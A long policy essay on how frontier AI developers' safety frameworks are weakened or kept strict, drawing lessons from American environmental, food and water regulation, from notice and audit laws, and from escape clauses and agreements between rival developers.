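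The meat inspectors' experience suggests that this person must be able to reject a bad plan as well as punish a company for departing from it. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. The United States did not, largely because it had too few inspectors for so many plants. The American chemical safety rules covered 25,000 facilities in one programme and more than 15,000 in another, whereas there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. If a government could hire the necessary experts, it could afford to examine each developer's plan in detail, so cost is a weaker excuse for the lack of such a review in California's law.

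A plan also needs some results that outsiders can check. Regulators could not measure the chance that a particular customer would fall ill, but they could test meat for salmonella. For AI, independent testers can measure how often skilled users get past a model's filters, or whether the testers can break into the servers that hold its weights. These tests do not measure the risk of catastrophe either, but a developer that fails them should not be excused because it followed its plan.

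A process duty with these three additions can replace much of an outcome duty that nobody knows how to enforce. Otherwise, the public mainly learns what a company intends to do. Employees, journalists and courts can still find that useful. But a company with an inadequate plan can comply in full, and its compliance may reassure people who have not read the plan.

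## Whether to relax an unmeetable standard or keep it as an aspiration

When no developer can meet a safety standard, a legislature or company can lower it to a level developers can reach or keep it as a statement of what safety requires. People who want to lower it usually argue that an unreachable goal makes developers behave worse. Their opponents reply that such goals often turn out to be reachable, and that lowering the standard hides how far short the industry falls.

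### The case for an achievable goal

Karnofsky defended Anthropic's rewrite by comparing two requirements in the old policy. One required Anthropic to make its biological filters much harder to jailbreak before releasing an ASL-3 model. This was difficult but possible, and he thinks the company would not have managed it without the policy. Researchers prioritized the filters, and busy teams across the company helped install them and deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

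ASL-4 had no such effect. Karnofsky and others thought it required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without a pause that might last years. Staff could try long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement took effect late.

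He concluded that a goal should be "ambitious but achievable". He suggested that a runner trying to beat a personal best will finish a race faster than one trying to set a world record. The wrong goal can also draw effort away from better ones. He worries that by concentrating on the theft of weights, Anthropic neglected routine security work that would have helped against many other threats.

But the two requirements differed in more than difficulty. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4, so vagueness may explain the lack of urgency just as well as difficulty. And the company could not release an ASL-3 model until the filters were ready, so Karnofsky's success story is about an achievable goal with a penalty for missing it. The 2026 policy has achievable goals without that penalty. Karnofsky replies that most of the pressure came from staff knowing that the leadership had publicly committed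 to the goal. Anthropic's early completion of its jailbreak-testing goal in October 2026 partly supports him, though the company judged its own success.

Strict standards may also lead to fewer standards. The policy analyst John Mendeloff made this argument in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called it one of the paradoxes of the regulatory state. An agency that wants a very strict limit needs more evidence to defend it in court, so each rule takes more time and staff. Industry had sued over every major rule from the American workplace safety agency except a 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics. That rule did not demand the largest technically feasible reduction.

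Mendeloff also cited estimates of the cost per cancer death prevented by five workplace rules. The figure was $20.2 million for arsenic and $18.9 million for benzene, but less than $200,000 for asbestos, which accounted for almost 90 percent of the deaths prevented. He suggested that an agency might do more good by issuing five new rules a year that each halved exposure than by issuing one that cut exposure by 95 percent.

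He expected unions and environmental groups to answer that strict rules protect people better in the long run. Suppose 20 substances each kill 100 people a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. An agency that issues five moderate rules a year, each halving exposure to one substance, covers all 20 in four years and then prevents 1,000 deaths a year. An agency that issues one strict rule a year, each cutting exposure to one substance by 95%, prevents more than 1,000 deaths a year from its eleventh year, and eventually 1,900. But the strict agency has not prevented more deaths in total until the nineteenth year. If new hazards keep appearing, as they do with AI models, it may never catch up.

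Mendeloff admitted that the evidence for his theory was much weaker than its logic. He also saw that industry might accept looser rules and then oppose the additional rules. The best example supporting the theory is still the EPA's reluctance to list toxic air pollutants, which Dwyer blamed on symbolic legislation.

The theory applies less well to some AI safeguards, because half the protection may not give half the benefit. If deaths fall in proportion to emissions, halving emissions roughly halves the harm. But a state's hackers need only one way into a data centre, so a company that closes half the possible routes may not stop them at all.

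The last argument for relaxing an unmeetable standard is that people who see a rule broken repeatedly may stop respecting other rules. At NASA, Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times in a row, and by the end it hardly constrained anyone. AI companies' promises can weaken in the same way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers of the policy's 2026 rewrite consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. He expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

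However, those observers were reacting to a company that had changed its rule openly, before breaking it. Withdrawing a promise can damage trust too, though Mowshowitz thinks breaking it silently would have been worse. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that the company should abandon it. But Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he wanted it held to account for breaking its word. An unmeetable promise may therefore justify changing the rule without excusing whoever made the promise and benefited from it.

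### The case for leaving the standard alone

When the Senate took up the Clean Air Act in 1970, Muskie said that Congress's first responsibility was to establish what public health required, regardless of what seemed feasible, and that people and industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* treats this principle as the foundation of the law. Moore was counsel to the Senate's environment committee from 1978 to 1989, so he was defending a system he had helped to maintain.

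Muskie's approach separates how much protection people need from how much industry can provide. Suppose experts believe a model needs SL5 security, but its developer can reach only SL3. Under a law that requires SL5, the developer is visibly two levels short. If legislators lower the requirement to SL3, the developer can report full compliance although the weights are no safer, and a director or customer who reads only the compliance report would not learn about the gap.

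A standard that current technology can't meet can also create a market for inventions, as car emission limits did for catalytic converters. If companies only have to do what is already feasible, a supplier with an expensive new safeguard may find no buyers.

Claims that a standard is infeasible usually come from companies that would gain from relaxing it. Moore quotes a letter to Muskie in which General Motors' president said that meeting the 1975 car limits "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". By 1973 the EPA judged that GM could meet two of the three limits on most of its cars, if it could get enough catalysts. The president qualified his claim with "as far as we know" and may well have believed it, but even a sincere company can have little incentive to look for evidence that it is wrong.

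In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA*, the US Supreme Court considered a power company's claim that it could not feasibly meet limits on sulphur dioxide. Each state had to write a plan for meeting national outdoor air standards, and had to meet the health-based standards within three years of the EPA approving its plan. In May 1972 the EPA approved Missouri's plan, which limited sulphur dioxide in the St Louis area. Union Electric obtained one-year variances for its three coal-fired power plants there. Two of the variances had expired by May 1974, when the EPA notified the company that its plants were violating the plan.

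Union Electric then asked a court to review the EPA's approval, arguing that it had become impossible to comply. It said that low-sulphur coal was too scarce and expensive, and that nobody had developed reliable equipment for removing sulphur dioxide. It also said that the equipment on the market was unsatisfactory and would cost more than $500 million to install and over $120 million a year to run.

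In June 1976 the Court ruled unanimously against the company. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that Congress had intended to make companies develop controls that might at first appear infeasible. The House had proposed meeting the health standards within a "reasonable time", while the Senate wanted a three-year limit whether or not it could be met, and the final law included that limit. The EPA therefore could not reject a state's plan as infeasible, and neither could a court reviewing the EPA's approval. A state could even adopt a plan stricter than federal law required and accept that it might lose an industry.

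The law softened the ruling by letting companies raise infeasibility elsewhere. Union Electric could ask Missouri for another variance or a change to the plan, and perhaps take its case to the state courts. If an area could not meet the national standards in time, the governor could ask the EPA for up to two more years, provided the state imposed reasonable interim controls. The EPA could also give a company a reasonable time to comply when it issued an order. A company that could not comply might therefore get more time, but could not have the plan struck down for everyone. Union Electric later became part of Ameren, whose Labadie plant received a presidential exemption from the mercury limits in 2025.

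### Does "ought implies can" excuse a developer?

According to the principle that "ought implies can", usually associated with Immanuel Kant, nobody can have a duty to do something impossible. If no developer can make a powerful model adequately safe, the principle seems to remove the duty to make it safe.

But the disputed standards usually forbid a developer to release, or sometimes to train, a model without adequate safeguards, rather than require it to build a safe model. A developer that cannot provide the safeguards can still comply by not going ahead, so a rule against unsafe deployment is unmeetable only for a company that has already decided to deploy. Marshall made the same point in a footnote to the Union Electric ruling, where he wrote that no plan was literally infeasible because a polluter could always shut down.

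The principle does excuse developers from some badly written duties. If a law required every developer to keep the total risk from all AI systems below 1 percent, and several rivals each imposed a 1 percent risk, a developer could not meet the standard even by closing down. Legislators would have to limit each company's own contribution or write a rule that bound all the companies to a limit on the combined risk. The principle also excuses a developer from protecting model weights that someone has already published, because the developer cannot get them back.

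A company may be able to stop operating and still have good reasons not to. In the Union Electric case, Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but worried that cutting off a city's electricity could damage public health more than dirty air would. He could not believe that the government would let this happen, and thought Congress would have struck a different balance if it had foreseen the danger.

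Powell's objection is strong for a power station that supplies a whole city but much weaker for an unreleased AI model, because people can keep using the old model, as OpenAI's customers did when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If hospitals or utilities came to depend on a model, though, an order to withdraw it could cause the kind of harm he had in mind.

AI developers object instead that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite. Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused then would look alarmist and might even help its rivals raise money.

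This could justify continuing, but it concerns the effects of stopping and doesn't show that the company is unable to stop. A developer that relies on it should admit that it could obey the rule and explain why it believes obeying would do more harm. Outsiders could then ask questions that the developer would avoid by claiming it can't comply, such as which rivals would gain, how soon they would catch up and how much worse their safeguards are.

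Mowshowitz mentions a virtue-ethics argument from Drake Thomas that a developer should not impose a material risk of extinction on the planet. On this view, a rival's recklessness does not make it acceptable to do the same. Even someone who judges actions only by their results should give the developers' objection less weight against a law than against a voluntary promise, because a law also restrains the rivals it covers.

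### The ban on additives that cause cancer

The Delaney clause of 1958 banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. Congress later added similar clauses for colour additives and animal drugs. Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had to ensure that these substances were safe. The FDA interpreted "safe" to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which had never meant zero risk. The Delaney clauses removed the FDA's discretion once a substance was found to cause cancer.

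Manufacturers could obey the ban by leaving the substance out, but it became more demanding over time even though its wording did not change. Chemists learned to detect smaller traces in food, so the FDA had to treat more substances as additives. More sensitive animal tests also revealed more carcinogens, including some that companies had used for years.

The FDA tried to make a *de minimis* exception for risks too small to matter. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although they had caused cancer in test animals. Cane reports that in *Public Citizen v. Young* the FDA estimated the risk of cancer at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. It considered any lifetime risk below one in a million acceptable.

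If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive at the time had faced these risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would probably have caused none, since the expected number was about 0.013. These estimates were uncertain, but even if the FDA had underestimated the orange dye's risk a thousandfold, the true risk would have been one in 19 million, still well below the limit. With a tenfold underestimate, the red dye's true risk would have exceeded the limit.

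The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the approvals. The federal appeals court in Washington concluded in 1987, "with some reluctance", that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks (Justia reproduces the opinion). The same court held that year that "safe" in the Clean Air Act did not mean free of risk, but the Delaney clause left much less room for interpretation. In 1992 another federal appeals court rejected a similar exception for pesticide residues in processed food.

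Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and requiring a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for them instead. The clause's ban still applied to other food additives, colour additives and animal drugs, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished the clause. The FDA relied on the clause in January 2025 when it withdrew approval for the food dye Red No. 3.

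The 1996 law was also stricter than the old rules in some ways. It applied the new test to residues in raw food, where the EPA could previously weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. It covered harms other than cancer and generally required an extra margin of safety for children. Congress made roughly the trade that Mendeloff recommended in 1981, accepting a less absolute rule that covered more hazards.

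The case for relaxing the ban on Orange No. 17 was good because the evidence suggested the public would lose almost nothing. It did not depend on whether manufacturers found the ban difficult. AI developers cannot yet make a comparable argument about catastrophic risk, because nobody can estimate that risk well enough to show that even a tenfold error would not matter.

### Outdoor air after the missed deadlines

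For outdoor air, Congress instead kept the health limits in force when cities failed to meet them. After the states missed the first deadlines in the 1970s, it set a new one of 31 December 1982. Areas with severe problems could get extensions to the end of 1987 if they adopted measures such as vehicle inspections. Moore reports that the vast majority of the areas in violation got extensions and then missed the second deadline. From 1983 to 1985, 76 areas with about 130 million inhabitants exceeded the health standard for ozone.

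Urban air improved anyway. By 1988, Americans were driving nearly a trillion more miles a year than in 1970, but violations of the health standards had become less frequent and less severe. Lead levels in people's blood had fallen along with the use of leaded petrol. New power plants regularly had equipment that could remove at least 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. But Moore notes that smog was at its worst in a decade when Congress began its next revision.

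The outdoor standards account for only part of the improvement. Much of it came from separate limits on cars, fuel and power plants, which companies had to meet directly. But the outdoor standards gave local governments a reason to inspect vehicles, since a failing area could lose federal highway money or face a ban on new sources of pollution. They also showed how much work remained. If Congress had redefined clean air in 1987 as whatever the worst cities had achieved, all 76 areas would have complied immediately without making their air any cleaner.

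In 1990, Congress kept the health standards but weakened the deadlines. Under the general rule that Moore describes, an area that misses its deadline gets a new one, normally within five years but up to ten if the EPA agrees. If it misses that deadline too, the process starts again, and there is no limit on the number of extensions. An area given ten years each time could miss two deadlines and still have until the end of the thirtieth year. The EPA considers whether pollution controls are available and feasible when it grants the longer period, so Moore expected deadlines to depend on existing technology instead of forcing the development of new technology.

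He also thought the new penalties were too weak. In the areas with the worst smog, a company could face a fee of $5,000 for each excess ton of certain pollutants, while controls in places such as Los Angeles could cost as much as $39,100 per ton. A company could therefore save money by paying the fee instead of installing the most expensive controls, though it would still have a reason to adopt any measure that cost less than the fee.

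Some places did need more time. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that even the strictest available measures would not bring the worst areas into compliance within ten years. That justified giving Los Angeles a later date, but not automatically renewing every missed deadline. Moore may also have been too pessimistic about the 1990 law as a whole, since it restored the original nitrogen oxide limit for cars.

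### Keeping the full standard beside an interim one

Legislators or companies can also keep the full standard published and add a less demanding one that is binding in the meantime. The interim standard gives companies a goal they can reach, which answers much of Karnofsky's objection. The full standard lets outsiders see how much protection is still missing and lets suppliers see what customers will eventually need. Karnofsky himself wanted Anthropic's policy to include recommendations for the whole industry, so that governments would have a plan to enforce if political support for strict regulation grew.

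Anthropic's table lists its own plans in one column and those recommendations in the other. The recommendations bind no one and have no deadline for taking effect, and Anthropic can change its own plans, so the table only resembles a two-tier standard. A true interim standard would bind the company, and someone else would have to approve any delay in moving to the full standard.

When a standard is relaxed, it is especially important whether the limit tightens automatically or only when the regulator acts. Suppose expert attackers get past a developer's filters in 16 percent of attempts, and the full standard allows 1 percent. A law could set a limit of 8 percent after two years and halve it every two years, reaching 1 percent after eight. A developer stuck at 4 percent in the sixth year, when the limit was 2 percent, would have to ask for an extension and explain what it had tried. If the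 law instead kept the limit at 8 percent until the regulator tightened it, the developer would benefit from every delay. It could also expect tightening to be difficult, because the regulator would have to prove that a lower limit was feasible.

A law on the security of model weights might require SL3 within a year, which RAND's estimate suggests is feasible, and keep SL5 as the full standard for models that the most capable states would try hardest to steal. But a company at SL3 would still be exposed to those states, so an interim standard helps only if people can tolerate the remaining danger until the full one takes effect.

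That was a reasonable bet for car exhaust, but it is a poor one for a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The interim standard for such a model should forbid training or release until the necessary safeguards are in place. The developer could still work on less dangerous models, and the public would lose a new product but not an essential service. The case for a binding prohibition is even stronger if it also covers the developer's main rivals.

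Anyone who wants to lower the full standard permanently should show that it requires more protection than people need, as the FDA could plausibly argue for Orange No. 17. Evidence that companies struggle to comply can justify giving them more time or help with the cost, but it does not show that a weaker standard would be safe.

An aspiration with no binding rule beside it is the least useful arrangement, though it may be all that one company can offer while its rivals are free to continue. It still has some value if the company publishes how far it falls short and keeps the original wording when progress is slow. The company should avoid calling it a commitment, because employees, customers and governments may make decisions expecting the company to stop.

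## How weakening can be resisted or made visible

When a company admits how far it falls short of a standard, outsiders learn something only if they can also tell when the standard changes. The mildest protection is to require companies to announce and explain each change. Stronger measures forbid some changes, bring in outside reviewers, or reduce pressure from rivals.

### The duty to publish and justify

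California's SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, the duty covers only developers above the law's revenue threshold, so a smaller company with an equally capable model can change its policy without giving a reason.

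The law does not clearly require a developer to give notice before making a change. A developer might relax a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 10 June and publish its explanation on 1 July, although the attorney general could argue that the old text stayed binding until the new one was published. The section also doesn't define "material" or require the developer to disclose the old wording, an estimate of the effect on risk or the name of whoever approved the change.

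SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, so the justification still has some legal weight. A company might break this rule if it gave a technical reason for a change when its real reason was that it would miss a deadline. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and motives are hard to prove. Companies may also redact the documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could examine it later.

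A larger gap is that the duty applies only to the framework a company publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents, and Williams and Freund note that these include a Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic weakened only its Responsible Scaling Policy, it might not have to justify the change to California. Legislators could close the gap by extending the duty to any published policy that a developer presents as governing its models.

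Anthropic's own rule is stricter about timing. The company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. For some versions it also provides a redline, a copy that marks every added and deleted word. In late May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions had redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause, but its changelog entry only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation.

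When a policy is completely rewritten, a table that matches each old commitment to its replacement, or marks it as deleted, would be more useful than a redline, which would be almost unreadable. Williams and Freund did part of this work themselves and found that Anthropic's policy had dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They could only guess that Anthropic no longer expected these risks to lead to catastrophe.

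### A change notice for May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 and explained the change better than most companies do, so the case is a good test of what a fuller notice would add.

| Item | What a complete notice would contain | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | The standard explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | This, in the changelog and on its policy page |
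| New text | The standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | This, with a redline |
| Reason | Why the models do not need protection against these people, and whether the company could have met the old text in time | An answer to the first question only |
| Effect on risk | How many employees could steal the weights, how likely a theft is under each text, and how much harm could follow | A statement that the few capable employees do not significantly affect the risk |
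| Approval | Who approved the change, when, and whether anyone objected | Nothing about this particular change |
| Review | A date or event that would make the company reconsider | Nothing |

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside analysis of version 2.0, quotes the standing rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Readers could infer from this rule that the board had approved the rewrite, but they could not learn whether the Trust had agreed.

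More importantly, the notice omitted whether Anthropic could meet the old text. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood the standard to cover sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which would have been unrealistic in the time available, while others had always understood it to require less. His account does not establish that lack of time caused the change. But if the notice had included a line on whether the company could meet the old text, Anthropic would have had to answer that question eight days before it activated ASL-3.

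On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". SB 53 was not yet in force, but under that law a company that considers a change minor may conclude that the change is not material and needs no justification. A better rule would require notice of any change that removes an attacker, a risk or a type of model from a standard, however short the edit.

### Rules against backsliding

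A company that only has to give notice of a change can weaken any rule, as long as it is willing to explain why. American water law is stricter. Factories and sewage works need permits that limit what they discharge, and section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act restricts when a new permit may be looser than the old one. Congress added the section in 1987, according to Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*. The section applies when a regulator set a limit case by case and the EPA later issues a looser national guideline, and also when a limit comes from a state's own standards. EPA regulations extend the restriction to most other permit conditions.

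EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists six exceptions. A regulator may relax a limit if:

- the plant has changed substantially;
- new information would have justified a looser limit originally;
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law;
- events beyond the permit holder's control, such as a natural disaster, left no reasonable remedy;
- another section of the act allowed the regulator to modify the permit;
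- the permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

The last exception covers a standard that the permit holder cannot meet. The permit holder must first try to meet the limit, and the regulator may then relax it only to the level the equipment actually achieves. Suppose an AI law required that expert attackers get past a model's filters in no more than 2 percent of attempts, and a developer that had installed every required safeguard could reach only 3 percent. Under a similar exception, its new limit would be 3 percent, even if it had asked for 10.

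Revised regulations do not count as new information. In one of the EPA's examples, a sewage works is violating its limit for faecal bacteria when the state loosens the standard on which that limit is based. The operator asks for a correspondingly looser limit, but the regulator must refuse because the river is still too dirty.

Even when a permit holder qualifies for an exception, the act also forbids any relaxation that would cause a violation of water quality standards or national guidelines. The EPA gives the example of a factory whose permit allows it to discharge 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but which discharges 100 and asks for a limit of 100. The water does not meet its quality standard, but new modelling shows that it would if the factory discharged 75. The regulator may raise the limit to 75, but no higher.

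AI regulators could copy the exceptions more easily than the minimum standard. Water quality standards exist independently of any permit, whereas American AI laws set no level of safety that a developer's framework must achieve. Without such a minimum, a ban on backsliding would only preserve whatever each company wrote first. The ban would also be harder to apply. A limit of 75 is clearly looser than one of 60, but OpenAI's 2025 revision tightened its framework by making the critical cyber threshold easier to reach and loosened it by dropping self-replication as a trigger. A regulator would have to examine each change separately, or a company could offset a serious loosening with an unimportant improvement.

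Companies might also respond to a rule against backsliding by promising less. *Antibacksliding*, a legal article on the water rules, compares a permit to a contract and advises permit holders to be wary of limits that are difficult or impossible to meet. A factory has to negotiate its limits with a regulator, but an AI developer writes its own framework and could leave out difficult limits. The rule would therefore work better for legal requirements than for voluntary promises.

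### Waivers

Even a well-written law will sometimes need waivers. The carmakers' extra year and the toxic air exemptions both had time limits, but only the carmakers had to prove their case in public. A regulator should make each company apply separately for a waiver, with test results that outsiders can challenge, and should publish its own findings.

A time limit is also weak if the regulator considers each renewal on its own. Suppose a one-year waiver carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If it is renewed twice, the total risk over three years is about 5.9 percent, but each application covers only 2 percent. The applicant should have to justify the total risk and show what it did with the time it already had.

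### Escape clauses that a company must invoke openly

A developer can also write an exception into its policy in advance. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested an escape clause for a careful company whose rivals refuse to slow down. The company could continue only if it believed the risk from the others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

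METR's version is much more demanding than the clauses companies adopted. OpenAI's clause, for example, requires the company to judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, so the company can present the decision as safe. Under METR's version, the company would have to admit that its models might contribute to an immediate catastrophe. METR did not explicitly require the company to tell the public, but a warning given to all employees would probably become public quickly.

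Karnofsky, who helped METR with the wording, no longer expects such an announcement to have much effect. He thinks the original idea was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. While the evidence remains ambiguous, he expects that an announcement would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn from it that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. This was one reason he rewrote Anthropic's policy early instead of waiting to use its escape clause.

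He may be right about the public, but nobody has tested his forecast by invoking a clause like METR's. The announcement would also be useful without public alarm. Directors who had received a written warning could not later claim ignorance, employees could decide whether to stay, and a regulator would have a reason to investigate. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a Risk Report which finds the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction.

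Another weakness of the clause is that it requires an admission so damaging that a company would rather amend its policy than invoke the clause. Anthropic amended its policy before the situation the clause described had arisen. An escape clause therefore needs an accompanying rule on amendments. The company also has to make the clause as prominent as the promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and had said at most that it would change as the company learned more.

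### Audits and embedded evaluators

Notices and clauses depend on the company reporting its own conduct honestly. Illinois will add an outside check under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. They must also justify material changes to the framework within 30 days, as in California.

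The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

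Checking each action against the version of the framework in force at the time would make it harder for a company to ignore a promise and then quietly delete it. Suppose a framework requires tests every three months, but the developer takes four months and then changes the required interval to six. An auditor who checks only the current text will find nothing wrong, while one who uses the earlier text will report a deviation that readers can connect with the later change. The value of the Illinois audit will depend partly on which method auditors choose.

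An audit of this kind cannot show the public whether the framework was strict enough. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks, and a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review has the same limit because it covers the main procedures in the policy and excludes "substantive outcomes".

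It is also difficult to ensure that reviewers are independent. Under the Illinois law, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer chooses the auditor and may be able to choose a more lenient one next year. Nonprofit reviewers can have other conflicts of interest. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees have many social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the organisations best qualified to review the company. When Anthropic argued that there were no well-established organisations for this work, Williams and Freund replied that it could help create them by committing to hire them. The Illinois law will create some demand for such organisations from 2028.

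Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access, can notice a change much earlier than a yearly auditor. They may see staff stop using a safeguard before anyone edits the policy. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic led to a public disagreement over whether the company had crossed its own threshold, which a check of paperwork would probably have missed. But the access that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 is voluntary, and Apollo Research's time inside OpenAI is short. An agreement would protect standards better if it required the company to show evaluators any proposed weakening before the board voted and let the evaluators publish their objections.

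Changes to a company's own structure would also help. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models and receives reports of violations. Employees can also report violations to someone else, and the board must approve changes to the policy, so the officer has less freedom than Mulloy had at NASA. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust only has a right to be consulted on changes. If Anthropic required the Trust's consent to relax the policy, someone outside management could block the change. Williams and Freund suggest another easy improvement, which is to require board approval for the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

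### Keeping count from outside

Anyone can track published policies without a company's permission. METR maintains an index, *Published company policies*, to encourage comparison and criticism, and says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. A reader who compares old and new versions of a policy can find changes that the company did not mention.

Lapsed promises are harder to find than rewritten ones, because no text changes. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after RAND's report on model weights came out. A reader commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that RAND had published the report in May 2024 and the list had never appeared. Anthropic did publish an outline of its planned measures that October, but described it as non-binding. To catch such lapses, a tracker has to record when each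 promise is due as well as its wording.

Scorecards turn such records into a number that newspapers can report, but the number depends on what the scorer counts. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps seven, breaks one and deletes two before they fall due. It has kept 87.5 percent of its promises if the scorer counts only the eight in its current policy, but 70 percent if the scorer counts all ten. Companies can therefore improve their scores by deleting promises if scorers use the current policy.

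Even under the stricter method, a company that makes two easy promises and keeps both scores 100 percent. A good scorecard would include a separate rating for the strength of the promises and give more weight to a broken promise to pause than to a late blog post. Public attention can change a policy without making it stricter, as when readers' questions led Anthropic to clarify its AI research threshold.

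### Agreements that bind rivals

All of these measures discourage a company from weakening its standards, but they don't remove its fear of falling behind. METR expected in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic now takes a similar view. It says in its July 2026 policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to be lenient. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until then.

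Anthropic's existing commitment to match its rivals shows why companies need more than separate promises. It applies only if there is strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 90 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would provide it would be about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent. A single secretive company would therefore release Anthropic from this commitment, even if that company's safeguards were excellent.

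Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The default matters a great deal because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty would have kept the stricter standard in place under the old policy, but now it leaves the looser one.

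Rival companies could restore the stricter default by agreeing that each would keep the common safeguards until an independent body confirmed that another had abandoned them. Companies could not make that judgment themselves. The body would need access to every company's evidence, so its work would resemble that of the embedded evaluators, except that the same rule would bind all the companies.

Karnofsky doubts that the companies want such an agreement. He thinks the race is not mainly a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If so, a voluntary agreement would leave out the companies that matter most, and only governments could bind them. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes, as it argues, that regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, it should campaign for regulation harder than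 it has.

### The danger of locking in mistakes

If every revision brings accusations of betrayal, companies will keep bad rules. Karnofsky says he began pushing for a rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and thinks the old version distorted the company's work in the meantime. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. Williams and Freund also welcome revisions, since they do not expect today's frameworks to suit future models.

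Much of this objection no longer applies if rules are easier to tighten than to relax. A company should be able to tighten a rule immediately, correct an ambiguity by publishing both versions, and relax a requirement only with a full notice and outside approval. If a requirement itself proved dangerous, for example because it mandated a security tool with an exploitable flaw, the company could suspend it at once and justify the decision within days.

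When rules are easier to tighten than to relax, a company may refuse to promise a new safeguard that it is unsure will work, because withdrawing the promise later would be difficult. It could instead adopt the safeguard for a trial year and publish the end date and a test of success at the start. If the trial failed, the requirement would expire as announced. To end the trial early, or to change the test after seeing the results, the company would have to follow the full procedure for relaxing a standard.
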